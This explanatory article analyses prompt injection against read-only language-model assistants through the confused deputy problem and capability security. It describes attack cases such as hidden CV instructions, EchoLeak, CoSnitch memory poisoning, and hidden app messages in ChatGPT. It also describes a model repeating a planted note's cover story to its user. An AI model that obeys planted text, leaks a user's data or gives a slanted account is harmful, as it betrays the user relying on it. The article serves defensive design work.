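# Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem in read-only language-model components

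## What a read-only component is and why it seems safe

A read-only component is a part of a software system in which a large language model reads data and produces output but has no tool meant to change or send anything. A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, shared drives, databases and server logs so that staff can ask questions about them in ordinary language. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that makes the model follow the writer's instructions when it reads the text. Read-only components are exposed to this attack because many of them can open private records and also read whatever strangers send in. Security engineers have an older name for the general pattern, in which a party with fewer rights tricks a program into misusing the program's rights. They call such a program a confused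 deputy.

### Components that only answer

Enterprise search is the broadest example. An employee asks when a contract expires, and the component searches the company's documents and replies. Microsoft 365 Copilot does this among other jobs, and Microsoft says its sources include calendar events, emails, chats, documents and meetings. A mail summariser has the narrower job of reducing an inbox to a few lines. A log analyst reads server activity records and explains, for example, why a server failed overnight.

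Some of these components produce hardly any text. A ticket classifier reads a customer's complaint and returns a category and a level of urgency. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that reads each candidate's CV and scores whether it meets the requirements.

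The definition includes the word "meant" because a component counts as read-only based on the tools its designers gave it. A list of those tools doesn't show every effect the component can have.

### How a question becomes a context

A model bases each answer on what it learned in training and on its context, which is all the text it receives for that answer. Ordinary software assembles the context in a few steps.

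1. The developer supplies standing instructions, for example that the model is a financial assistant and should be brief.
2. The user types a question.
3. The software searches the connected data for passages that match the question and copies them in. This step is retrieval. Microsoft uses the word "grounding" for the stage at which Copilot takes the user's prompt and consults Microsoft Graph, the service through which it reaches an organisation's data.
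4. The model reads the whole and generates an answer.

The American standards agency NIST (2025) illustrates the process with a user who asks for the net income of a company, ACME, in the first quarter of 2020. The software finds two documents about that quarter's results and places them in the context, and the model's answer is $2.5 billion, down from $3.6 billion a year earlier. When the user then asks about "their" operating cash flow, the model can link "their" to ACME because the earlier exchange is also in the context.

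In this example, the software selected the documents used to answer the user's question. A person who asks about ACME may never learn which passages the model read or who wrote them.

Nothing inside the model enforces a separation between instructions and data. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes them as "glued together" into one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Developers can mark a passage as data, and models have learned to give such marks some weight, but the marks can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in the passage. David C contrasts this with databases, where an attacker can sometimes slip a command into a field meant for data (SQL injection). Programmers can prevent that with properly built queries, which never let the database treat the field as a command. A language model only predicts the next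 token from the text so far, so it has no corresponding place to apply such a fix.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

According to a history by AI Engineer, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. David C attributes the problem to a mistaken assumption by the developer, who joins trusted instructions to untrusted content and then treats the response as though a firm boundary had separated them.

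The attack is direct when the attacker is the user and types input meant to override the developer's instructions. It is indirect when the instructions are in data that the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. AI Engineer credits Greshake and collaborators with demonstrating the indirect form in 2023. In the recruiting example, a candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to approve the application, without ever using the recruiter's software. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect attack is often the system's user, who has done nothing unusual.

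Many people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its maker has forbidden. Willison complains that developers who make this mistake dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else. For a component that reads one person's mail, indirect prompt injection is the serious form. The mailbox's owner gains little by tricking the assistant into revealing mail they can already open, but a stranger could gain a great deal.

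### The mail assistant

A hypothetical assistant at a company can search and read one employee's 40,000 messages and a shared drive of contracts, budgets and personnel files. It answers in a chat window and has no tool to send a message, edit a document, move a file or delete anything.

A stranger with no account or password at the company, who knows only the employee's address, sends the employee an email. It joins the other 40,000 messages, and the employee may never open it. A week later the employee asks the assistant what suppliers have written about renewing their contracts. The stranger's email matches the question, perhaps because the stranger wrote it to, so the software copies it into the context along with genuine supplier emails and a page or two from the shared drive. The context now contains the company's instructions, the employee's question, confidential terms and the stranger's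 text.

The model may well ignore any instructions in that prose, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will. As Willison notes, models do not behave identically every time, so an attack that fails once can work later.

### The case for thinking it safe

It is understandable that people would call the mail assistant safe. Engineers have long treated reading as less dangerous than writing, and for good reason. A program that only reads cannot wipe a drive or pay a false invoice, and if it goes wrong, someone can usually run it again.

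Software makers have built this habit into their infrastructure. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a tool's maker attach hints about the tool's behaviour, including one that marks it as read-only. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* tells developers that this hint means the tool only reads data and is "safe to auto-approve". Salesforce's *General Best Practices* likewise expects a well-behaved client to run read-only tools automatically and to ask for confirmation before running destructive ones. A post on the protocol's official blog (2026) says more cautiously that a read-only tool might get automatic approval if it comes from a trusted server.

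The read-only hint indicates whether a tool changes anything. The protocol has a separate hint for tools that reach systems beyond their own server, and Outreach sets it on every tool it offers. A tool can therefore be read-only and still interact with outside systems, so the read-only hint does not by itself establish that a tool is safe.

Access control is another reason a read-only component seems safe. Microsoft restricts Copilot to work content that the user already has the right to open, and Salesforce runs every tool call with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. Under such rules, the mail assistant can show the employee only what the employee could have found alone. This stops a curious colleague from using the assistant to browse salaries, but it does little about the stranger, whose text would exploit the employee's own rights.

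The point about audience is more persuasive, because the answer appears only to one person, who is entitled to everything in it. If the stranger's text did cause the model to recite a confidential contract, only someone already allowed to read the contract would see it. An answer in a chat window also does nothing until somebody reads it and decides to act. OpenAI reasons similarly in *Lockdown Mode*, its advice on an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. It rates read actions in trusted apps as a lower risk for carrying data out because they have no write-side effects, but adds that they can still be sources of the sensitive data an attacker wants.

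Publicly recorded incidents of prompt injection are also rarer than the alarm about it suggests. In August 2026, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) issued a new ranking of risks to language-model applications, based on what it counts as thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried.

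Finally, models have become harder to fool. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, using products available in July 2026. Across 72 scenarios of indirect injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the programming tool Claude Code, running in its "auto mode", where an automated check takes over approving the model's actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and an earlier study gives reason for caution. In October 2025 a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, adjusting each attack until something worked. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally been published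 with rates near zero.

The newer result deserves weight because it concerns much stronger models, but it applies only partly to the mail assistant. A check that screens actions can catch a dangerous command from a programming tool, but a mail assistant that goes wrong may produce only a paragraph of ordinary-looking text.

### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb let designers apply the intuition about reading and writing. Both are based on the assumption that some injections will get through.

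Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from a system with all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to influence the system, or no way to get the data out. Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove, because an assistant is of little use if it can't read mail or can read only mail from friends.

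Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October of that year, builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent (a model that can use tools) should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
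- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only with a person's approval or some other reliable check. Adding "change state" to Willison's scheme makes it cover sabotage as well as theft.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker, and the bot complies because it has a tool for sending mail. One remedy Meta offers is an [AB] configuration, in which the bot still reads both strangers' messages and private ones but may send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. The mail assistant is more restricted because it has no sending tool, so it is acceptable on a plain reading of the rule. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram that accompanied the rule even labelled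 the overlap between any two circles "Safe".

Willison admired the rule but soon objected to that label. In a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, he pointed out that combining untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state can do harm even where no private data is involved. His objection concerns [AC] and does not address [AB], the mail assistant's pairing.

A harder question about [AB] is whether the mail assistant really lacks [C]. Another of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's private details. To keep it within [AB], Meta would stop it from visiting web addresses it has composed itself. Meta therefore treats a request for a web page, which most people would call reading, as a possible outgoing message. Willison also counts loading an image or offering a link for the user to click as external communication. A list of the mail assistant's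 tools would not show whether its chat window displays images or live links.

### Leaking and misreporting

An attacker who steers a read-only component can aim at two main harms. Leaking is a breach of confidentiality: private data reaches someone with no right to it. Misreporting is a breach of integrity: the answer is false, slanted or incomplete because planted text steered the model. (NIST also lists attacks on availability, which make a system slow or useless. They are a nuisance here more than a danger.)

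Products whose users asked only for an answer have already leaked data. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* recounts the best-known case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak secrets through displayed output without any action by the user. It has since been fixed. A case from January 2026 more closely resembles the mail assistant. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how a user asked the Superhuman mail program to summarize recent messages, and one untrusted email caused the program to send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman issued a fix.

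An attacker can make a component misreport what it reads without needing a way to send data out. NIST describes demonstrations in which indirect injection made a system summarise its sources wrongly, repeat information the attacker chose, or hide certain sources from the user. Suppose the mail assistant leaves the cheapest supplier out of its answer about renewals, and the employee signs the wrong contract as a result. No data has left the company and no file has changed.

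Defences against data leaks can fail to prevent misreporting. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still produce an incorrect answer when Lockdown Mode is on. Meta's Rule of Two does not cover "misinformation in the agent's response", which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That ranking seems doubtful whenever someone will spend money based on the answer.

The case for the mail assistant's safety therefore depends on an assumption that its defenders seldom state, which is that a component with no tool for writing or sending cannot affect anything outside the chat window.

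## The confused deputy problem and the capability answer

That assumption conflates what a program may do directly with what it can bring about through others. Access control researchers have distinguished the two for decades. They usually start with an accident in which a company lost its billing records even though every program followed its rules.

### A lost billing file at Tymshare

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A system directory called SYSX held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output.

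1. Tymshare's programmers wanted statistics on which language features customers used. They changed the compiler so that it recorded these in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and built that file's name into the program.
2. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license". The operating system allowed any program with this licence to write to files in its own home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.
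3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there, and it did.
5. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

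Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them all. The compiler can't refuse to write output files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to name such files. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code for writing debugging output was correct until the programmers added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

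Lecture slides from UT Austin reverse the order of events. In their version, the compiler already has permission to update the billing file, and the flaw appears when a new feature lets users choose where debugging output goes. Either change looks harmless to the person making it, so this kind of flaw is easy to introduce.

Tymshare patched the system with a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing whether to open a file under its own licence or under the customer's rights. A request to open BILL would fail under the customer's rights. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and programs also had rights over things other than files. Hardy had already found the rules for opening a file hard to manage, and the last time he wrote them down, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

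### Ambient authority

The customer supplied the name BILL, but the compiler's permission to write to that file came from Tymshare. The operating system combined the two without recording where each came from. It checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, when it should have checked whether the customer was.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program's rights apply to whatever it names, and whoever supplied the name never has to show a right to that object. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens or stays shut depending on who is in front of it. Unix files work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, presents no particular credential, and succeeds or fails according to the account it runs under.

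*Robust Composition*, Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, illustrates the excess authority this style of naming requires by comparing two Unix commands, `cp` and `cat`, both of which can copy one file into another. `cp` receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs the user's rights over every file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's shell can open the two files first and pass it file descriptors, which are handles to open files. `cat` then needs only the right to read one file and write the other, although ordinary Unix systems run both programs with all the user's rights.

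### References that cannot be forged

A capability joins the name and the right that Tymshare's system kept apart. It is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants a right to use it. In the object-capability model, which Miller traces to a 1965 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, a program is a collection of objects that can affect each other only by sending messages along references they already hold. An object can't make up a reference. (The programming language C++ fails this test, because a programmer can turn an ordinary number into a pointer to a place in memory.)

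Miller gives objects human names to make the rules easier to follow. An object called Bob can come to hold a reference to an object called Carol in four ways:

- **Initial conditions.** Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood.** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to Carol.
- **Endowment.** Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in.
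- **Introduction.** Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that includes the reference to Carol.

It follows that "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can create one. One can find the most that Bob could ever reach by tracing the paths from the existing references.

Under these rules the attack on Tymshare fails. The programmers give the compiler a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output opens a file using the customer's own rights, then passes the compiler the open reference. A customer who tries to open BILL is refused before the compiler starts. Passing the compiler the word "BILL" doesn't help, because text alone can't open a file. The compiler now holds two references for two purposes, and its code specifies which one to use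 for each. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than their conventional equivalents, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based system KeyKOS, and so had a commercial interest in that claim, but the argument about BILL doesn't depend on it.

The capability model has an important limit for components that read, because it controls references and not information. Miller treats plain data, such as a number or a piece of text, as available to anyone who can work out what it is. References can be made revocable. Instead of giving Bob a direct reference to Carol, Alice can give him a "caretaker", a small object that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Miller also describes a more thorough version, the membrane, which wraps every reference that passes between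 the two sides in either direction. The membrane lets plain data through unwrapped because, according to a comment in the code, data provides "only irrevocable knowledge". A mail assistant handles this kind of data, so once the text of a contract is in its context, revoking its access to the contract does not remove the text.

### Permission and authority

Miller also distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority, a difference that the case for the mail assistant's safety overlooks. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects it causes through other programs that respond to it. Suppose Bob has no permission to write to a system's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob requests there. Bob then has full authority to change the file because he can do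 so through Alice.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the same example for reading. Bob can't open the password file, but Alice can, and she sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read a file that the system's access rules deny him, though an administrator who looked up his rights would find nothing wrong.

Permissions are easy to list, which is why people rely on them, but Miller classes any analysis based on them alone as unsafe. What matters is eventual authority, *EA*, meaning everything a program will turn out to be able to affect. Nobody can calculate *EA* in general, because it depends on how all the programs involved will behave. An analyst can instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it:

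*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*

*TA* is the bound from topology, on the assumption that every program might do anything its connections allow. *BA* is a tighter bound that also accounts for behaviour the analyst has good reason to trust, such as a caretaker's refusal to forward messages after Alice has switched it off. An effect outside either set is also outside *EA*. The thesis defined these notions only informally, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

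The tighter bound isn't much help with a language model that reads strangers' mail, because the designer can't be sure how the model will behave when it reads that mail. A cautious designer therefore has to fall back on *TA* and list every person and system that the model's output can reach.

The mail assistant has permission to search and read the messages and the shared drive, and to put text in a chat window. Its authority also includes whatever the employee does after reading an answer, whatever the browser does to display it, and whatever any other program does with a copy. Because its authority is wider than its permissions, the assistant may be able to affect things outside the chat window even though it has no tool for sending or editing.

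Miller acknowledges that even a tightly confined program can misbehave. His thesis gives the example of a corrupted game of Solitaire with rights only to its own window, the user's clicks and one file for saved scores. Miller calls such a program "annoying, but not a threat", because the worst it could do is stop the user from playing or lie about the score. A false answer from a mail assistant could be more serious, since it may be all an attacker wants.

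### A user without the right

Tymshare lost a file because a program wrote where it shouldn't have. The same mistake can disclose a file when a program reads on behalf of someone with no right to see it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally. They draw a system's access rules as a graph in which *R* is the set of permitted links, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. When a model with tools (the agent) accesses some target at a user's request, a confused deputy attack occurs if

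(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In their example, an authenticated employee asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The employee has no right to open the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks, so it answers the request.

The formula is too broad if taken literally. The programmers wanted Tymshare's compiler to update STAT for customers who couldn't write to that file, but every such update met the formula. A tool that told staff the average salary in their department might meet it too. Siu and colleagues add the missing part when they say that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions and not its own. Someone still has to decide, for each tool, whose permissions should apply.

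The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant, FailMed AI, to demonstrate this flaw. A patient logs in and asks questions about their own history. To answer, the model itself fills in a patient number and calls a tool that returns the records for whatever number it receives.

Quarkslab logged in as patient 1 and asked the assistant for another patient's history, and the assistant supplied it. The team then added a sentence to the developer's instructions saying that the model could access records only for the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. Next they gave the assistant a web page that looked like a diabetes study and contained a hidden comment telling the model to retrieve and print patient 2's records. The model did so despite the added instruction.

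The fix was a few lines of ordinary code in the tool. Before fetching anything, the tool compared the requested number with the identity in the user's login session and refused if they differed. Quarkslab then restored the weaker original instructions and tried the hidden comment again, and the tool denied the request. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and a newer one might well have ignored the comment, but the check blocks the request even if the model follows the comment.

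The patient number corresponds to the file name BILL, and the tool's unrestricted access to the database corresponds to the home files licence. Quarkslab offers a second fix that is closer to a capability. It removes the patient number from the tool, so neither the user nor any planted text can name another patient, and the tool can fetch only the record of whoever is logged in.

### A stranger's text and the user's own rights

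The mail assistant doesn't have Quarkslab's flaw, because it opens only what the employee may open, and the employee is the one asking. If a stranger's email steers it into fetching a confidential budget, the file system correctly finds that the employee has a right to the budget and releases it, and every other access check in the chain is also correct.

Under the formula that Siu and colleagues propose, no confused deputy attack has occurred, because the user and the agent both have a link to the target. If the stranger took the user's place in the formula, the condition for an attack would be met. But the stranger never logged in or made a request, so nothing prompts the access-control system to check what the stranger may see.

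Siu and colleagues class this case as indirect prompt injection and give it a different test. An attack occurs when the model takes an action because of instructions from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. If a cooking assistant follows an instruction in a stranger's online recipe to bake something at 350°F, only the first condition is met, because the user wanted it to follow the recipe. If a summarising assistant sends customer data elsewhere because of instructions in an email, both conditions are met.

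This test is far harder to apply than a check on a salary request, where software looks up two entries in a table of rights. Software that detects planted instructions would have to establish which passage in the context caused the model's action, then judge whether the action served the user's purpose. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would do this "oracles" and accept that perfect implementations may not exist.

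Their framework is also unclear about attacks that stay within the task. In one example, a recipe page specifies which of the user's payment methods the cooking assistant should use to order ingredients. They treat this as a violation, even though placing the order serves the user's task. But under the combined formula a page later, following an instruction from an unauthenticated source is not a violation if the resulting action serves the task, so the payment instruction would be allowed. The same problem arises with a slanted answer. If the mail assistant leaves out the cheapest supplier because of an instruction in an email, it has still produced a summary of supplier emails, as the employee requested. Whether the test detects this depends on how much information the oracle has about the missing supplier.

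Whether a steered mail assistant counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that has to manage authorities from several sources, as Tymshare's compiler did. The mail assistant hardly qualifies, because it takes instructions from several sources but gets all its rights from the employee. It fits David C's looser definition well, in which a privileged component makes a privileged request on behalf of a less privileged attacker. The looser definition describes the danger better, since the stranger does get the use of the employee's rights. The narrower one helps explain why the old remedy stops working. Tymshare could separate the customer's rights from the compiler's, but the mail assistant has only the employee's rights.

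### Why passing references does not cure the model

In December 2025 David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that developers should think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but in his view they can't do the same for a language model, because the available defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack with safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement, and to assume that an attacker who steers the model can do anything its tools allow. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

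Quarkslab appears to contradict this by concluding that the confused deputy problem "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". Both are right, but about different situations. FailMed AI released records to someone with no right to them, and an authorisation check stopped it. The mail assistant's authorisation checks already work, so they need no repair. Injection attacks succeed less often against recent models but remain possible, whereas a capability design would have made it impossible for the Tymshare customer to direct the compiler's output to BILL.

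Passing references would have protected Tymshare's billing file because the compiler's code would always have used one reference for statistics and the other for debugging output, and nothing in a customer's source code could have swapped them. The mail assistant has no such fixed arrangement. The model receives the employee's question and the stranger's email in one context, and it chooses what to search for and what to write based on all of it. Replacing every file name in the system with an unforgeable reference wouldn't change this. The stranger doesn't need to supply a reference to the budget because the assistant already holds one, which the employee was entitled to provide.

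Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), proved that ordinary programs can have the same weakness. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for each memory location an attacker wants to change, the attacker either has no influence over the final value or could have written that value directly. They then test small programs under capability rules. The attack on the compiler fails, as expected, because the attacker can't produce a reference to the protected file.

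Other attacks still succeed. In one, the deputy holds its own reference to a protected location and copies into it the contents of a location the attacker can write to. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls. In both cases, the attacker passes no forbidden reference and only influences how the deputy uses one it already has. Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks if neither the deputy's code nor the memory it starts with contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. They add that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is to track which parties have influenced each value and stop attacker-influenced values from reaching protected locations. This earlier approach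 is related to the information-flow controls that some designers now apply to language models.

The proof concerns writing, and the programs in it may read anything they hold a reference to. It still fits misreporting closely, because the stranger can't write in the employee's chat window but their email influences what the assistant writes there. It fits leaking less closely, because the harm then depends on where the data goes, not on what value ends up in a protected place.

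Rajani and colleagues also had to allow for legitimate influence. A customer of the compiler can properly affect the bill, for example by submitting a longer program, so their definition lets a programmer mark code where outside influence is acceptable. A mail assistant needs that exception nearly all the time. An employee who asks what suppliers have written wants the suppliers' emails to shape the answer, but a planted instruction can arrive in the same paragraph as a genuine price.

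David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is clear enough for a component that can send mail or delete files, since software can disable those tools as soon as a stranger's text arrives. But the mail assistant's only significant privilege is reading, so it would have to lose access to the mailbox and the shared drive when it reads the stranger's email. By then, the software may already have copied the confidential terms into the same context.

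## How untrusted text gets in and takes effect

A stranger can exploit the employee's rights through text only if the text reaches the model's context and the model then acts on it. Attackers have many ways to get text into the context. The model won't always act on it, and the best recent models are much less likely to do so than earlier ones.

### Mail, files and retrieval

Anyone who knows an email address can put text in its mailbox. Outsiders can often add text to a company's internal records too. Salesforce, for example, can turn enquiries from a public web form into sales leads. Willison describes how Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security used this feature in 2025 to plant instructions that took effect when an employee asked Salesforce's AI about the lead. Salesforce has since closed the route the attack used to send data out.

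Planted text has no effect until retrieval selects it. Many retrieval systems split documents into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software converts the user's question in the same way. It then scores every passage *d* against the question *q*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

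score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The passages with the highest scores go into the context. The scores don't depend on who wrote a passage, so a stranger's email can get in as easily as a colleague's unless the designer adds a separate filter.

The attacker writes the document *d* but has to guess the user's question *q*. An email about contract renewals will score well when the employee asks about suppliers and badly when they ask about annual leave. An attacker who can't predict the question can cover many subjects in one message. Varonis' *EchoLeak in Microsoft Copilot* describes how the attacker repeated the planted text across sections of an email on different topics, which gave the email more chances of matching whatever the user asked.

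### Text that arrives as the user's own words

If a component can open web pages, a page's owner can show it text that is hidden from people. Willison reports a demonstration by Ayush Paul, whose site showed its planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, so a person checking the page would have found nothing odd. Anthropic has fixed the vulnerability that Paul used to extract data.

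Users also paste in text themselves, such as a paragraph from a website or an email they want explained. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to give the most weight to system messages, which come from the platform, less to the user's messages, and the least to the output of tools. An email that the software retrieves therefore gets the least weight, but the same email pasted into the question box gets the weight of a user's message, because the software can't tell that someone else wrote it.

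A link can have the same effect without any pasting. Some assistants accept links that contain a question, which the assistant places in the input box for the user to send. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how the security firm's researchers bypassed the sending step in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. They asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a question automatically, then followed up on each explanation. One answer mentioned an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled, but it still worked when the researchers added it to a link. When a victim clicked the link, the attacker's question ran immediately in the victim's logged-in session, with access to any mail and files the victim had connected. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a similar one-click attack, SearchLeak, on the business version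 of Copilot.

### Text that stays

CoSnitch also included a way to make planted text persist in Copilot's memory, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. Varonis put hidden instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise the page. Copilot returned an ordinary summary and saved the attacker's text to its memory. The entry had no expiry date and changing the password didn't remove it, so the user had to find it in the memory settings and delete it. In one test, Varonis used a planted memory to make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as posing no risk.

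Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives their severity as 8.8 out of 10 and says users don't need to do anything, because Microsoft made the fix on its own servers. Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals exploited the flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers attacks on memory in the business version too, through flaws that Microsoft has patched.

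Memory is useful to an attacker because an instruction saved there can influence conversations on any subject, whereas an email has to match a question each time to enter the context. Memory also makes the label "read-only" doubtful, because an assistant that saves notes for itself is changing stored data, even if its designers never thought of memory as a tool.

### Apps that share a conversation

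ChatGPT can run other companies' apps inside a conversation. Wang and colleagues counted 888 apps in May 2026, up from 122 the previous December. All the apps in a conversation share its context, so a user can find a flight with one and add it to a calendar with another. OpenAI also lets apps post messages into the conversation. For instance, a language-learning app can ask the model for a practice sentence after a quiz. Wang and colleagues found that the function for posting these messages accepted two undocumented settings. One gave the app's message the rank of a system message, and the other hid the message from the user.

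In the researchers' demonstration, a malicious app posts a hidden instruction to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches. When the user later asks for a hotel in Tokyo, the model sends a search for Osaka to a legitimate booking app. Another version makes the model call the legitimate app's tools immediately, without a user request. The researchers tested six current ChatGPT models, including GPT-5.5 Thinking, and report that both versions worked on current models. They call this a confused deputy attack because the malicious app gets the model to use the legitimate app on its behalf.

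OpenAI had not removed the settings when the paper appeared in June 2026. Removing them would make such messages weaker and easier to notice, but Wang and colleagues regard the shared context as the main problem. It doesn't record which app wrote what, and OpenAI designed it that way so that apps could work together.

### Why a model may follow what it reads

At each step in writing an answer, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token *x*ₜ from all the tokens before it:

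P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The stranger's email is among those earlier tokens, so it contributes to every probability the model calculates. Training can make the model less likely to obey a command in the email, but the model can still obey it.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express a successful attack as an approximate equality. Let *I* be the genuine instructions, *T* the data that trusted software generated (such as a sender's address), *U* the text that outsiders can write, and *A* the attacker's addition to it. Then

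LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

In other words, the model produces nearly the same output as it would if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in its data wouldn't be a good solution, since users want it to follow some, such as the steps of a recipe. The difficult cases are planted requests that look like part of the job. The security vendor Reco put a note in a customer record that prompted Claude Fable 5 to look up an unrelated company's deal. The model ran the search and repeated the note's cover story, telling the user it was checking so that they wouldn't "step on an existing deal". Reco sells protection against such attacks, and a single example is weak evidence of how often they work. But the model needed only a search tool to comply, and the mail assistant has one.

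### A measurement on older models

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models complied with crude attacks. The experiment used a fictitious banking agent from AgentDojo, a test environment in which a model completes tasks with simulated tools. While working on one of 16 customer tasks, the agent read planted text asking it to email the customer's personal details to an outsider. The agent could send email, so it wasn't read-only, but the experiment still shows how readily the models followed instructions planted in text they read.

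Most of the six models complied about 20% of the time, while Llama 4 complied about 40%. The results depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. When the request left out the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave away data in 93% of cases. When it asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. Safety training had apparently taught the models to protect passwords but not to consider who was asking. When the request combined the password with one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 18.75% of cases (three of 16 tasks).

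In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average success rate was about 15%. Attacks worked best when the user's own task involved extracting data, probably because the planted request then resembled the real one. Extracting data is most of what a mail assistant does. All six models are now well out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Marks, training and detectors

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried four defences on GPT-4o. Some stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but none did so on the larger set. All the defences except one, a detector, also made the agent worse at its ordinary work.

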